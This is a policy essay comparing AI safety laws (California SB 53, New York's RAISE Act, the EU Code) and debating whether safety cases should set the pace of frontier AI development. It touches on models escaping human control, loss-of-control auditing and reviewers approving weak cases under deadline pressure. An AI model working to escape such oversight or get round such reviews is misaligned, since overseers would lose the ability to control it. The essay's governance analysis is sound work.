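California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It does not have to argue that the risk is acceptable or hire an outside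 evaluator, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks, file disclosures and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped this ban. The amendments brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules.

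| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer justify the risk as acceptable? | Yes, if it signs the Code | No | No |
| Does a regulator approve the release? | No | No | No |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

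The European dates come from Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The American fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which also notes that both states count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Both state laws require a company to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to make a safety case before release, it breaks the law by releasing a model without one. This makes voluntary promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Google DeepMind's list of five factors, for example, would be hard to violate because it is optional.

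### Should safety cases control the pace of AI development?

Some people in the industry want to use safety cases to slow AI progress as a whole. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company must argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that it will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. OpenAI has proposed a similar rule that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not settled where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it.

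The main attraction of safety cases is that the developer has to prove its model safe, so regulators do not have to prove it dangerous. Safety cases are also more flexible than prescribed tests, because developers have to convince a reviewer and can use better methods to do so as they appear. If every developer had to make a safety case, cautious developers would also be at less of a competitive disadvantage.

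Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the burden of proof then works as intended, because a developer without a compelling case has to stop. Westover expects instead that reviewers with no agreed method would fall back on unprincipled judgement and, under pressure to continue, approve weak cases.

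Whether a deployment is approved can depend on which question the reviewer has to answer. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low, but rejected most of the company's argument. A reviewer who agreed with METR would have approved those models if asked whether the risk was low, but blocked them if asked whether Anthropic had shown that it was. If reviewers only have to decide whether the risk is low, the developer no longer bears the burden of proof, which is the main reason to use safety cases.

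Westover's objection is also stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Outsiders can check at least some of the evidence on misuse, but Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing for loss of control because there are no settled ways to measure the risk.

The evidence on whether companies will pause despite commercial pressure is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, and that it and Anthropic were slowing some releases or starting with selected partners, though neither was stopping. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so it shows that a company can pause work after a public incident, but it is weak evidence that a company would do so because a reviewer found a safety case unconvincing. A weak case would be harder to approve if risk limits were set in advance, people with no stake in the product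 had vetoes, and assessors could publish a negative verdict.

Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments does not prevent other dangers. Even a perfect test of whether a deployment would cause direct harm would not be enough, because someone could steal the model or the research behind it. A check on releases also does not cover internal use. Westover would restrict the use of new models for AI research, for instance by making companies wait six months. The Hugging Face breach supports the point about internal use, since it involved an unreleased model.

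The best reply is to require the argument earlier. OpenAI's guidelines call for it before training continues, and Google DeepMind requires adequate security for a model's weights before further development. Neither measure fully protects against the theft of research methods, which could help a rival build a different model. Guarding against that theft requires security rules for the whole company. Westover accepts that poor security may not justify a pause now, because more capable models could help companies secure their systems.

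Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A safety buffer helps only if the developer can predict how fast capabilities will grow. A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe. Slowing down now shows them that the company is serious, which a safety case does not do.

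Westover, on the other hand, warns that safety cases might stop development for too long, delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary get ahead. The two worries are compatible because a vague standard can be too lax for one company and too strict for another.

Westover's preferred limits on AI research would do little to prevent misuse of models that are already available. A six-month wait before researchers can use a new model would not stop a novice from asking it about viruses. Governments could therefore slow development with fixed limits and still require a safety case for each dangerous release. Westover objects to relying on safety cases to set the pace of development, but not to risk assessment itself.

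Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Separate teams could review the same safety case independently, and if they often reached opposite verdicts, Westover would be right that the judgements are unprincipled. Someone could also plant serious flaws in test cases and give only some reviewers a launch deadline. If reviewers without a deadline caught 16 of 20 flaws and those with one caught only eight, that would be good evidence that deadline pressure gets weak cases approved. Companies could publish how often reviewers refused a release. They could also check the accuracy of their forecasts, such as Anthropic's estimate of how often public jailbreaks would be available.

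Whether to control deployment or the work that comes before it depends on how many serious incidents begin with released models, stolen models and models used only inside a company. Developers and governments could start counting these incidents now, although the worst ones are too rare for anyone to answer the question soon this way.
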